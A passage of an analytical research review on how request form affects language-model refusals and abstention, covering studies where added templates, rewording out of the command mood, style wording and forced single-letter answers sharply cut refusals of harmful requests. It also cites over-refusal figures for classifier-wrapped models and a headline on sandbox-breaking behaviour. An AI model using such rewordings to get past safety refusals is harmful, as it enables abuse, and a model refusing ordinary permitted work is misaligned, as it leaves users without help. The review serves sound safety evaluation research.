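Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from Flan, a public collection of instruction-tuning data. On a task of identifying a short message's sentiment, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 on synonym versions of familiar templates and 0.48 on synonym versions of unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

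Shaib and colleagues classed a template as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. An unclear template would be classed as unfamiliar, and its synonym version would probably be unclear too, so this sorting can produce a drop in accuracy without any link between grammar and subject. Some groups also look tiny. Llama 4's four scores on familiar sentiment templates are all multiples of one sixth, which would fit a group of six items. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the tasks, so the researchers call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models.

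### What the templates did to refusals

In a safety test, Shaib and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from a public set and added a template from an unrelated kind of task to each one. OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of the requests without a template and 2.5% in the most extreme condition.

That is a huge drop, but the other versions of the same template suggest that grammar did not cause most of it. These are the refusal rates with the addition in the same position:

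| Version of the added template | Same grammar as the original | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | – | 40.0% |
| Exact | Yes | 2.5% |
| Synonym | Yes | 35.7% |
| Antonym | Yes | 19.5% |
| Scrambled | Yes | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase | No | 34.9% |

The synonym version is the fairest test because it keeps both the grammar and the meaning. It lowered refusals by about 4 points, and the paraphrase, which has different grammar, lowered them by about 5. The antonym and scrambled versions lowered refusals by about 20 points, but confusing text might do that for other reasons. Most of the drop to 2.5% seems to depend on the exact words, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

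Templates from mathematics tasks instead raised the refusal rate in eight of the ten combinations of setting and position, to as much as 78.5%. Shaib and colleagues describe these templates as lowering refusals less severely, but that is true of only the other two combinations.

The researchers also acknowledge that suppressed refusals do not always lead to harmful answers. The model may have followed the added text and written something useless. For GPT-4o mini, their evidence on refusals consists of individual examples. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can change refusal rates a great deal, but it is weak evidence that grammar is the reason.

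Familiar question forms may weaken abstention too. In experiments with invented people, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tied the form of a question to an attribute, such as a person's profession, during supervised fine-tuning. As the tie grew stronger, the model declined fewer questions about unknown people and made up more answers. Perplexity detected the invented answers almost perfectly when there was no tie, but became unreliable as the tie strengthened.

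### Eight grammatical forms of the same request

*Mood Matters* is a cleaner test of grammar because it rewrites the request without adding anything to it. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other forms that varied features such as mood, tense and voice. They ran each harmful prompt ten times on 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A model failed on a prompt if at least one response both complied and contained harmful material, according to a classifier.

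Every model did worse when the request was not a command. With the worst form of request, the failure rate rose by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). The same form was worst for all 16 models, so these figures do not come from choosing a different form for each model. The increase was larger in the bigger model in three of the eight families, so size did not reliably reduce it.

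Scoring each prompt by the worst of ten tries makes the gap between commands and reworded versions larger than most users would see. If the tries were independent, rates of 2% for a command and 10% for a reworded version on a single try would become 18% and 65% over ten. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap was 60 points over ten tries and 24 points with one greedy response per prompt. The ten-try rate is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but it isn't comparable with single-try rates from other tests.

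The classifier probably undercounted failures. Its labels matched a human's on 92% of 120 responses, and in nine of the ten disagreements it labeled a response a refusal when the human labeled it compliance.

Two existing defences did not remove the gap. One trains a model to return to refusing after the start of a harmful answer, which reduced the gap in Gemma 2 9B only from 25 to 19 points. The other, circuit breakers, disrupts a model's hidden states when it processes a harmful request. It activated reliably on commands, but requests in the other forms mostly got an ordinary refusal. Models with this defence also refused more of the harmless look-alikes.

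### Turning a command feature up and down

The researchers then looked for the cause in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder. They measured the model's refusal signal $R$ as the component of its hidden state along the refusal direction. For each feature $i$ in an early layer, with direction $d_i$, they estimated how much more of that feature would raise the signal later on:

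$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_h R$$

Here $\nabla_h R$ is the gradient of the refusal signal with respect to the early hidden state $h$. For small increases in activity, a feature with a score of 0.3 would raise the signal by about 0.3 per unit. They averaged the scores over harmful requests that the model had answered, and kept features whose activity differed between commands and another form. They then went through the highest-scoring ones by hand and chose those with labels related to grammar or phrasing.

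The strongest was a feature for commands. Across the seven other forms, Gemma had answered 97 harmful prompts. When the researchers turned the command feature up, it refused all 97. Turning up random features by the same amount produced refusals 18% of the time. The researchers found similar features in two larger models:

| Model | Answered harmful prompts refused after turning the feature up | Harmless look-alikes refused after turning it up | Refused harmful commands answered after turning it down |
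|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 58% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 44% | 3% |

In Gemma, turning down the command feature led the model to give some kind of answer to 23% of the harmful commands, but most of those answers were harmless. The feature is therefore enough to restore refusals but seldom necessary for them, and something else in the request keeps the model refusing in most cases.

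Random features are a weak control because the researchers chose the command feature partly for its predicted effect on refusal. A stronger control would be a feature with an equally large predicted effect but no connection to grammar. Without one, the experiment shows that the command feature can drive refusal, but not that grammar matters more than other influences on the refusal signal.

The same feature may contribute to false refusals. Without steering, Gemma refused 25% of the harmless look-alikes when they were phrased as commands, and fewer in most other forms. But in a separate check of 60 everyday requests phrased as commands, three models refused at most 1% of the time, so the command form seems to matter mainly when a request already looks suspicious.

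### Commands in the training data

A natural explanation is that models learn to refuse mostly from commands. The researchers checked the post-training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3, classifying the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the model and training stage, and 96% to 97% of prompts were in the active voice.

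These shares alone don't explain the gap. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety examples were more evenly balanced than the rest, yet both models still had the gap. Most commands in the data also come with helpful answers, which should train a model to obey commands. The gap probably depends on the ratio of refusals to helpful answers for each form in the training data.

A training experiment tests this more directly. The researchers trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, in which safety examples made up 1%. One run used safety examples phrased only as commands, another rewrote them in varied forms, and a third had none. These are the ten-try failure rates on harmful requests:

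| Safety examples | Commands | Form that was weakest at first | Average of all eight forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 66% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% | 41% |
| Varied forms | 23% | 8% | 12% |

Varying the safety examples cut failures on the weakest form from 85% to 8% and barely changed the model's scores on general ability tests. But failures on plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. The worst failure rate across all eight forms therefore fell from 85% to 23%, with commands now the weakest form. The researchers suggest that failures on commands rose because the varied run had fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of its data was still mostly commands with helpful answers. Adding the varied examples to the original ones, instead of replacing them, might avoid the problem.

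Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on who sends the requests. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are commands and the rest are spread evenly over the other forms. The model trained on commands alone would fail to refuse about 9% of harmful requests, and the model trained on varied forms about 20%. But the model trained on varied forms is much safer against an attacker who tries every form. The comparison lacks a false-refusal rate, which a developer would need before deciding to train on varied forms.

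The gap between commands and the weakest form was already 52 points in the run without safety examples, and training on command-only safety examples widened it to 85. More than half of the gap therefore appeared without any safety examples. That part could come from pretraining, from refusals left elsewhere in the data, or from differences in how easily a model produces a harmful answer in each form.

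### Wording that asks for a style

A request's form includes the kind of output it asks for as well as its grammar. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split each of 2,134 harmful requests from seven public safety tests into a harmful core and the wording that specified a style of response. Thirty-two of 36 models complied more often when the style wording was present.

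Removing the style wording can leave only a phrase that names a topic, and a model may respond to that with a definition or a question. The full request would then get more compliance partly because it asks for something specific. This is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the effect also appeared in a separate test where the researchers added their own style wording.

Their evidence for a link to training data is better than the evidence in *Mood Matters*. For the OLMo models, whose data are public, the style wording that raised compliance shared more two-word phrases with the instruction-tuning data than the wording that did not. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that all used one style. Compliance with harmful requests rose most sharply when those requests asked for the same style, and it made little difference whether the style wording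 came first or last.

Xiao and colleagues found that models responded to the meaning of the style request more than to its particular words or grammar. This fits poorly with Shaib and colleagues' results for synonym templates, where using a synonym removed most of the effect. The two experiments may involve different mechanisms, with the model in Shaib and colleagues' experiment recalling a specific training prompt and the models in Xiao and colleagues' following a general habit of producing a certain kind of output.

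Adding 50 safety examples in the matching style to 10,000 training instructions was enough to keep the models about as safe as before. On one style, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests rose by 39 points without safety examples and by 17 points with ordinary ones, but fell by 1.5 points with matched ones. The matched examples make the form useless as a cue, as did the matched harmless examples that Xue and colleagues used against false refusals.

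### Instructions about the answer format

A request can also limit what counts as a valid answer. Safety tests often do this when they measure dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied WMDP, a widely used set of 3,668 such questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the original questions and open-ended versions without the answer options.

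The models refused some of the open-ended questions, Llama far more often than Qwen, but they almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. On those versions, they were about as accurate on the questions they usually refused when open-ended as on the ones they never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows but is weak evidence of whether it would refuse to explain it.

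The researchers traced the change to the instruction to reply with a single letter. They measured the probability that Llama's answer would begin with "I", a word that began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 without the letter instruction and about 0.05 with it. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice had little effect. Three wordings of the letter instruction had similar effects.

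Inside the model, the refusal signal built up gradually on open-ended questions, while on multiple-choice questions the model settled on a letter within a few middle layers. The hidden states' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 for open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, but about 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

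To test whether choosing a letter blocks refusal, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads (the parts of the model that gather information from earlier tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability that the response would open with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. This result supports their explanation, but the ten heads account for only a small part of the fall from 50%. In Qwen, disabling the heads did not bring refusals back.

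A lower refusal rate may also be partly appropriate here, since choosing one letter helps a user much less than writing an explanation. That reasoning does not apply when the model must also justify or elaborate on its choice. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests in formats that left no option to refuse. On the English version, each model's highest failure rate ranged from about 4% for GPT-5 to nearly 100% for Qwen3-8B.

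Restoring an explicit option to refuse fixed most of the problem in stronger models:

| Model | No refusal option | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Chen and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of extra training. When they trained it only on refusals of harmful questions in this format, it learned to refuse the format and began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too. When they instead mixed 210 refusals with 210 harmless questions in the same format, the failure rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to 0%, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. The test was small and covered only one format, but it shows why safety examples in a new format need to be mixed with harmless examples in the same format.

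### Whether models fail to recognise the harm

A missed refusal could mean that the model did not recognise a reworded request as harmful, or that it recognised the harm but the refusal did not follow. *Mood Matters* argues for the second explanation, on the basis of a simple probe. The researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts and of harmless ones, and then classified a new prompt by which average its hidden state $h$ resembled more:

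$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

They computed the averages from commands only. The probe was right about 70% of the time on new commands and about as often on the same requests in the other seven forms. Failure rates, however, varied widely between forms.

The steady 70% is useful evidence that the information survives a change of grammar, but the signal is weak because guessing gives 50%. Each form had about 60 test prompts, so the sampling error on one score is roughly 6 points. The rewritten requests also kept much of the original vocabulary, so a probe that detected dangerous topics but not what the user wanted might be just as steady.

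Other harm probes have turned out to rely on wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy on data like their training data. The same probes detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data.

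Wang and colleagues then replaced the prompts' harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts harmless. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts to depart from the original phrasing, that share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, so alarming words affected their labels too.

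The probe in *Mood Matters* avoided part of this problem because all its training prompts, harmful and harmless, were commands on related topics, so it could not separate them by phrasing. This is probably why it scored 70% while the others scored 98%, and why its accuracy did not collapse when the grammar changed.

The steering experiment is better evidence that some recognition of harm remains. With the command feature turned up, Gemma refused every harmful prompt it had previously answered, but only 49% to 66% of the harmless look-alikes it had answered, depending on the form. The feature carries no information about harm, so the difference must come from something the model already represented about the requests. Kwon's finding that refusals tracked harm more than alarming words also supports this.

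Most likely, these models detect harm in a reworded request, though imperfectly, but the signal is often too weak to cause a refusal unless the request also has a familiar form. The evidence for this is strongest for small models and for changes of grammar. The answer-format experiment does not help to test this explanation, because it measured the refusal signal and not whether the model represented the question as hazardous. The success of varied safety data does not settle the matter either, since such data could teach a model to recognise harm in new forms or to act on harm it already recognises.

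A tester with access to hidden states could check this directly by using a probe to score the harm in different versions of the same request, and in a harmless partner for each version. If the version the model answered scores as high as the one it refused, the hidden states still encoded the harm but the model did not refuse. If the score drops towards that of the harmless partner, the hidden states encoded the harm less clearly after the wording changed. Average accuracy for each form can hide this difference, because the requests the probe misses may be the same ones the model answers.

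## Judging whether reasoning training removes these failures

Kirichenko and colleagues note that one might expect reasoning to help a model recognise an unanswerable question, but their results point against this. The expectation comes from how reasoning should help with look-alike inputs. To solve the gapped pencil problem, a model has to multiply 12 by the number of pencils in a box, and at that step it should find that the number is missing. With a reworded weapon request, it can begin by restating what the user wants, which should weaken the influence of the wording.

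Reasoning training could also make these failures worse. Developers mostly train reasoning on problems with checkable answers, so a model may learn that every problem has an answer, and a long trace gives it room to invent missing information. To tell whether reasoning helps or hurts, a tester needs to compare the same model with and without reasoning training, or at least with its reasoning switched on and off. Comparing two unrelated models also picks up differences in size, data and safety training. Most of the evidence from same-model comparisons concerns unanswerable questions.

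### Unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. It sorts the unanswerable ones by six overlapping reasons for abstaining: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's meaning is unclear. The main score is abstention recall.

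Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The two were a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training covers best. The training did improve accuracy on answerable questions, where s1.1 gave more correct answers than Qwen2.5.

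They then varied how long s1.1 could reason by cutting off its trace at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens and making it answer. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy, but abstention did not improve on GSM8K problems with their context removed, and it got worse on UMWP, a set of word problems altered to be unanswerable. The distilled Llama followed the same trend, while varying the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Some of the decline may come from the cutoff itself. A model interrupted after 512 tokens may say that it cannot answer because it has not finished, and on an unanswerable question that counts as a success. Checking how often the model abstains on answerable questions at each length would show how much this matters.

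The 24% is good evidence about these two models but weaker evidence about reasoning in general. Both learned to reason by imitating traces from other models, so we can infer little from the figure about reinforcement learning. The evidence on that is the drop in abstention after Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results at 70 billion parameters. Any further training without unanswerable questions might also make a model abstain less, whether or not it teaches reasoning. A control model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would separate the two explanations, but the study has none.

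### The same questions put to people

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues made a similar comparison with reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families. They used 500 test questions from QuestBench and its answerable originals, and 500 from AbstentionBench. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was.

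Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining, an effect that came from four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the change, and their main statistic is how much wider the gap between answering and abstaining is in the reasoning models. That gap can widen without any loss of abstention. Suppose a model abstains correctly 70% of the time before and after reasoning training, while its accuracy on answerable questions rises from 60% to 85%. The gap shifts by 25 points, although the model has only improved. Testers should therefore report abstention rates before and after training separately from the gap.

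Instruction-tuned models wrote about as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Before Tsvilodub and colleagues trained them further, four reasoning models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, despite an instruction to stop early. The longer traces on unanswerable questions agree with *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Yet when a judge model marked the sentences that discussed missing information, the first came within about the first 25% of the trace. In a 1,261-token trace, the model would therefore write some 950 tokens after raising the problem. The prompt partly explains the early mention, since it had just told the model to look for gaps.

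The researchers also recruited 126 people online and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person answered six questions drawn from a pool of 24, half mathematics and half common sense. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and in mathematics they were, if anything, slightly quicker on the unanswerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did.

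The human task was easier in one important respect. Participants saw examples of both kinds of question and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before typing anything, while the models wrote free responses and did not have to commit to a verdict. Even with this help, people were less accurate on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, mainly in mathematics. The comparison between people and models supports the claim about wasted effort better than the claim about accuracy.

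People and models also seemed to fill gaps differently. Someone asked who the prime minister is may name the leader of their own country. A model is more likely to assume a typical number, such as a box size of 10, and calculate with it.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A reasoning model that answers the pencil problem with the missing box size may not have noticed the omission, or it may have written "the box size is not given" in its trace and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw signs of the second failure. Traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than final answers, which were still definite. Counting the trace as part of the response did not solve this, because it made abstention less precise, particularly for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to keep questioning itself.

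Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separate the two failures with three measures. The detection rate (DR) is the share of underspecified questions on which the trace explicitly recognises that something is missing or ambiguous. The overall abstention rate (OAR) is the share on which the final answer abstains. Abstention at detection (A@D) is the share of detected gaps that end in abstention:

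$$\text{A@D} = \frac{\text{questions where the model detects the gap and abstains}}{\text{questions where the model detects the gap}}$$

In practice they divide OAR by DR. This is valid only if the model never abstains without first mentioning the gap. Five annotators checked this by reading 200 abstaining responses and found the gap mentioned in all of them.

They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the 30-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3, on missing-premise problems and four parts of AbstentionBench. They ran each model normally, and again with a prompt telling it to check first that it had all the necessary information:

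| Model | Prompt | DR | OAR | A@D | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | Normal | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | Check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 715 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Normal | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 960 |

With the normal prompt, both models abstained on only about 40% of the questions where they detected a gap. Answering despite a detected gap accounts for less than half of the missing abstentions, though. Out of 100 underspecified questions, the distilled DeepSeek model abstained on about 19, noticed the gap but answered anyway on about 27, and never noticed the gap on the other 55 or so. Even if it had abstained whenever it noticed a gap, it would have answered more than half of the questions. For Qwen3, about 40% of the failures to abstain followed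 a detected gap.

Without any training, the check-first prompt nearly eliminated the gap between how often the models noticed a missing premise and how often they abstained. It slightly lowered accuracy on answerable questions, from 91.8% to 89.1% for the distilled model and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen3. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models do not treat a missing premise as a reason to stop unless told to. The rest is a failure to detect the missing premise, which the prompt improved less. The study includes no versions of these models without reasoning training, so it does not show that reasoning training caused either failure.

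Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, come closer to saying that models know better. They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable problems adapted from mathematics contests and similar sources. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to write "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information. The responses fell into three groups:

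| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented the missing details | Reached no conclusion in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled into Llama, 8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| DeepSeek distilled into Qwen, 7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| DeepSeek distilled into Qwen, 14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

Scoring only finished answers would miss the larger group of failures in all five models. Difficulty also matters. Qwen3 8B abstained on 47% of a test sample of these problems but on 80% of the simpler word problems in UMWP, so results on contest mathematics may overstate how badly a model would do on the pencil problem.

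Liu and colleagues then stopped each failed trace at several points, at the word "wait" or at a paragraph break, and asked the model to answer there. The model correctly abstained at one or more of these points in 53% to 85% of the traces that had run out of tokens, and in 19% to 47% of those that had ended in an invented answer. Some of this could be luck, because a model that seldom writes "I don't know" at any one point may still write it at least once over many points.

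A better figure is how often the model abstained across all the stops. It was 70% to 87% in traces that had ended in correct abstention, 6% to 37% in those that had ended in an invented answer, and 10% to 28% in unfinished ones. The model was therefore inclined to answer for most of a failed trace and only sometimes abstained, so "erring knowingly" seems too strong a description.

When Liu and colleagues asked the models, at the same stopping points, to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation in 81% to 99% of the failed cases. This is good evidence that the models can locate a gap once told it exists, but poor evidence that they had noticed it unprompted. Asking them to explain why complete problems are unanswerable would show how readily they find fault with any problem.

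They also trained probes on hidden states from the traces to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most of the models. By then, though, a trace may contain sentences about missing information, which a text-only baseline would also detect.

### Altered versions of familiar riddles

Unlike a gapped problem, an altered riddle has an answer, usually an easy one, but it looks like a riddle with a different answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes an altered version of the riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer to the original is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because that is three days after Friday.

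They made 30 such pairs and gave each item ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave the items on paper to 100 people, six items each:

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick where there was none. Memory seems to be a large part of the cause. Given the first 40% of each original riddle and asked to continue it, some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model's odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high for riddles it had memorised as for those it had not, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high.

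Such items can be hard to score because they may have more than one valid reading. A cowboy who leaves on Monday, for example, could still own a horse called Friday. Fascendini and colleagues accepted any answer that resolved the puzzle logically, and their findings also held under their stricter preregistered rule. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), another test of altered puzzles, reduces the problem by rewriting open riddles as closed questions, such as a choice between two answers, which leaves fewer valid readings.

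The riddle results do not show whether reasoning helps. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the responses used a thinking mode, although they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. They switched it off because Qwen3.5's responses with thinking on kept running past the provider's time limit. The model may have reasoned at great length about one-line riddles, or the server may have been slow. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to reconsider.

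Reasoning helps on some look-alike inputs. It raised the accuracy of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model from 50% to 90% on logic problems where the question asked directly about the feature that distinguished the two members of a pair. With an altered riddle or a gapped problem, the model has to check, unprompted, whether the usual solution applies. The gains from the check-first prompt fit this explanation. A direct test for riddles would run all 60 items with thinking on and off, with a generous time limit, and then repeat both runs with a line warning that some riddles may have no trick.

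### Harmful and harmless requests

The best-known argument that reasoning helps with safety refusals comes from deliberative alignment, a training method OpenAI published in December 2024 with its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI taught the models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the policies before replying. It reported that the models resisted adversarial prompts better and refused fewer harmless requests. Improving both is unusual because reducing missed refusals tends to add false ones, as the safety prompt did for Mistral 7B on XSTest.

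Deliberative alignment taught models both to reason and what to reason about. It is therefore evidence that developers can use a reasoning trace to improve refusals, but not that a model trained to reason about mathematics will refuse more sensibly. Latif and colleagues started from the opposite concern, that reasoning tuning can make a model less safe, and worked on restoring safety afterward.

Recent results for deployed reasoning models come mostly from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards around it, gives failure rates on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the models without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The table converts its rates of harmless responses into rates of harmful ones:

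| Model | Harmful requests, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmful requests, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

These rates are far below those of the 2023 models on XSTest, but the trade-off between harmful responses and false refusals is still visible. For Fable 5.1, the claude.ai system prompt cut harmful responses by more than 90% and introduced a few false refusals. Without that prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic grades such responses conservatively, and many of them discouraged drug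 use.

The harmless prompts in this test are probably easy because they cover sensitive subjects but are clearly appropriate to answer. A score of 0% on them is weak evidence of how a model would handle harder look-alikes, such as those in Jordan's runs, where refusal rates reached 45%.

Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, on both the website and the API. For Claude models that let users turn thinking off, Anthropic combines the results of both settings into one figure. The table therefore can't show what reasoning contributes, but it does show that a model can always reason before answering and still do slightly worse on harmful requests than the model before it.

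In the longer conversations, Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, a form of the surface-cue problem that reasoning should in principle catch. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive and that the claude.ai prompt partly corrects them.

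### Refusals that come from outside the model

Users of these models also encounter refusals that don't involve the model's reasoning. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explained that safeguards would send queries on some high-risk topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, for a response. It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

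That average hides large differences between kinds of user. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". These figures mainly reflect the cautious classifiers Anthropic placed around the model rather than the model's own judgement.

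The rates can change quickly without any change in how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers around Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those around Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. A tester comparing two releases should record both what stopped each request and which model wrote the reply the user saw.

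### Whether the 2025 findings still hold

The models tested for the AbstentionBench result on reasoning are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and later studies of unanswerable questions have mostly used small open models. Gu and colleagues say their set includes frontier models and report abstention rates from 18.6% to 41.4%. But the 14-billion-parameter distilled model in their main results also has a rate of 18.6%, so the bottom of that range probably isn't evidence about the strongest systems.

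The widest test of newer commercial models is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, which Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes on its website. Its 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real terms in a plausible structure but make no sense. Three judge models mark each response green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it flags a problem but still engages with the premise, and red if it answers as though the question were valid. The test covers 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, up to early 2026.

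The share of green responses ranged from 2% to 91%:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 12% | GPT-5.4, 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37% |

Arena found that extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting bad questions, and it suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever they receive. This broadly agrees with AbstentionBench, which tested weaker models on a different kind of bad question. Arena's chart includes only models that did worse with reasoning, so it does not show how much reasoning helped other models.

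The Claude results are the main evidence against treating the 2025 finding as a general rule. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, since neither size nor reasoning explains the jump. Larger models did tend to detect more nonsense, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, well above the trend, while the larger DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%. Arena's conclusion seems likely, though the test doesn't show what Anthropic did differently.

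BullshitBench has two weaknesses. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that dismissed every technical question would get a perfect score. The green score also depends on how the model words its answer. On the pencil problem, a model that pointed out the missing box size and then offered a worked example with boxes of 10 would probably get amber, the same mark as one that mentioned the gap in passing and relied on an invented number. A critique titled *BullshitBench v2*, which reanalysed 8,000 of the responses, argues that the test measures a blunt style of refusing along with the ability to detect nonsense. Some of the difference between companies' scores could come from style.

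Doing well on nonsense questions does not seem to predict doing well on altered riddles. Claude's 4.5 and 4.6 models led BullshitBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop from genuine to altered riddles, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. Rejecting a nonsense question and setting aside a remembered solution are apparently separate skills, so neither test can replace the other.

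There is little evidence on abstention in the newest models. Anthropic reports that on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. So abstention does not necessarily improve from one generation of reasoning models to the next. But questions about obscure facts differ from questions with a missing premise, where reasoning could help a model notice the problem.

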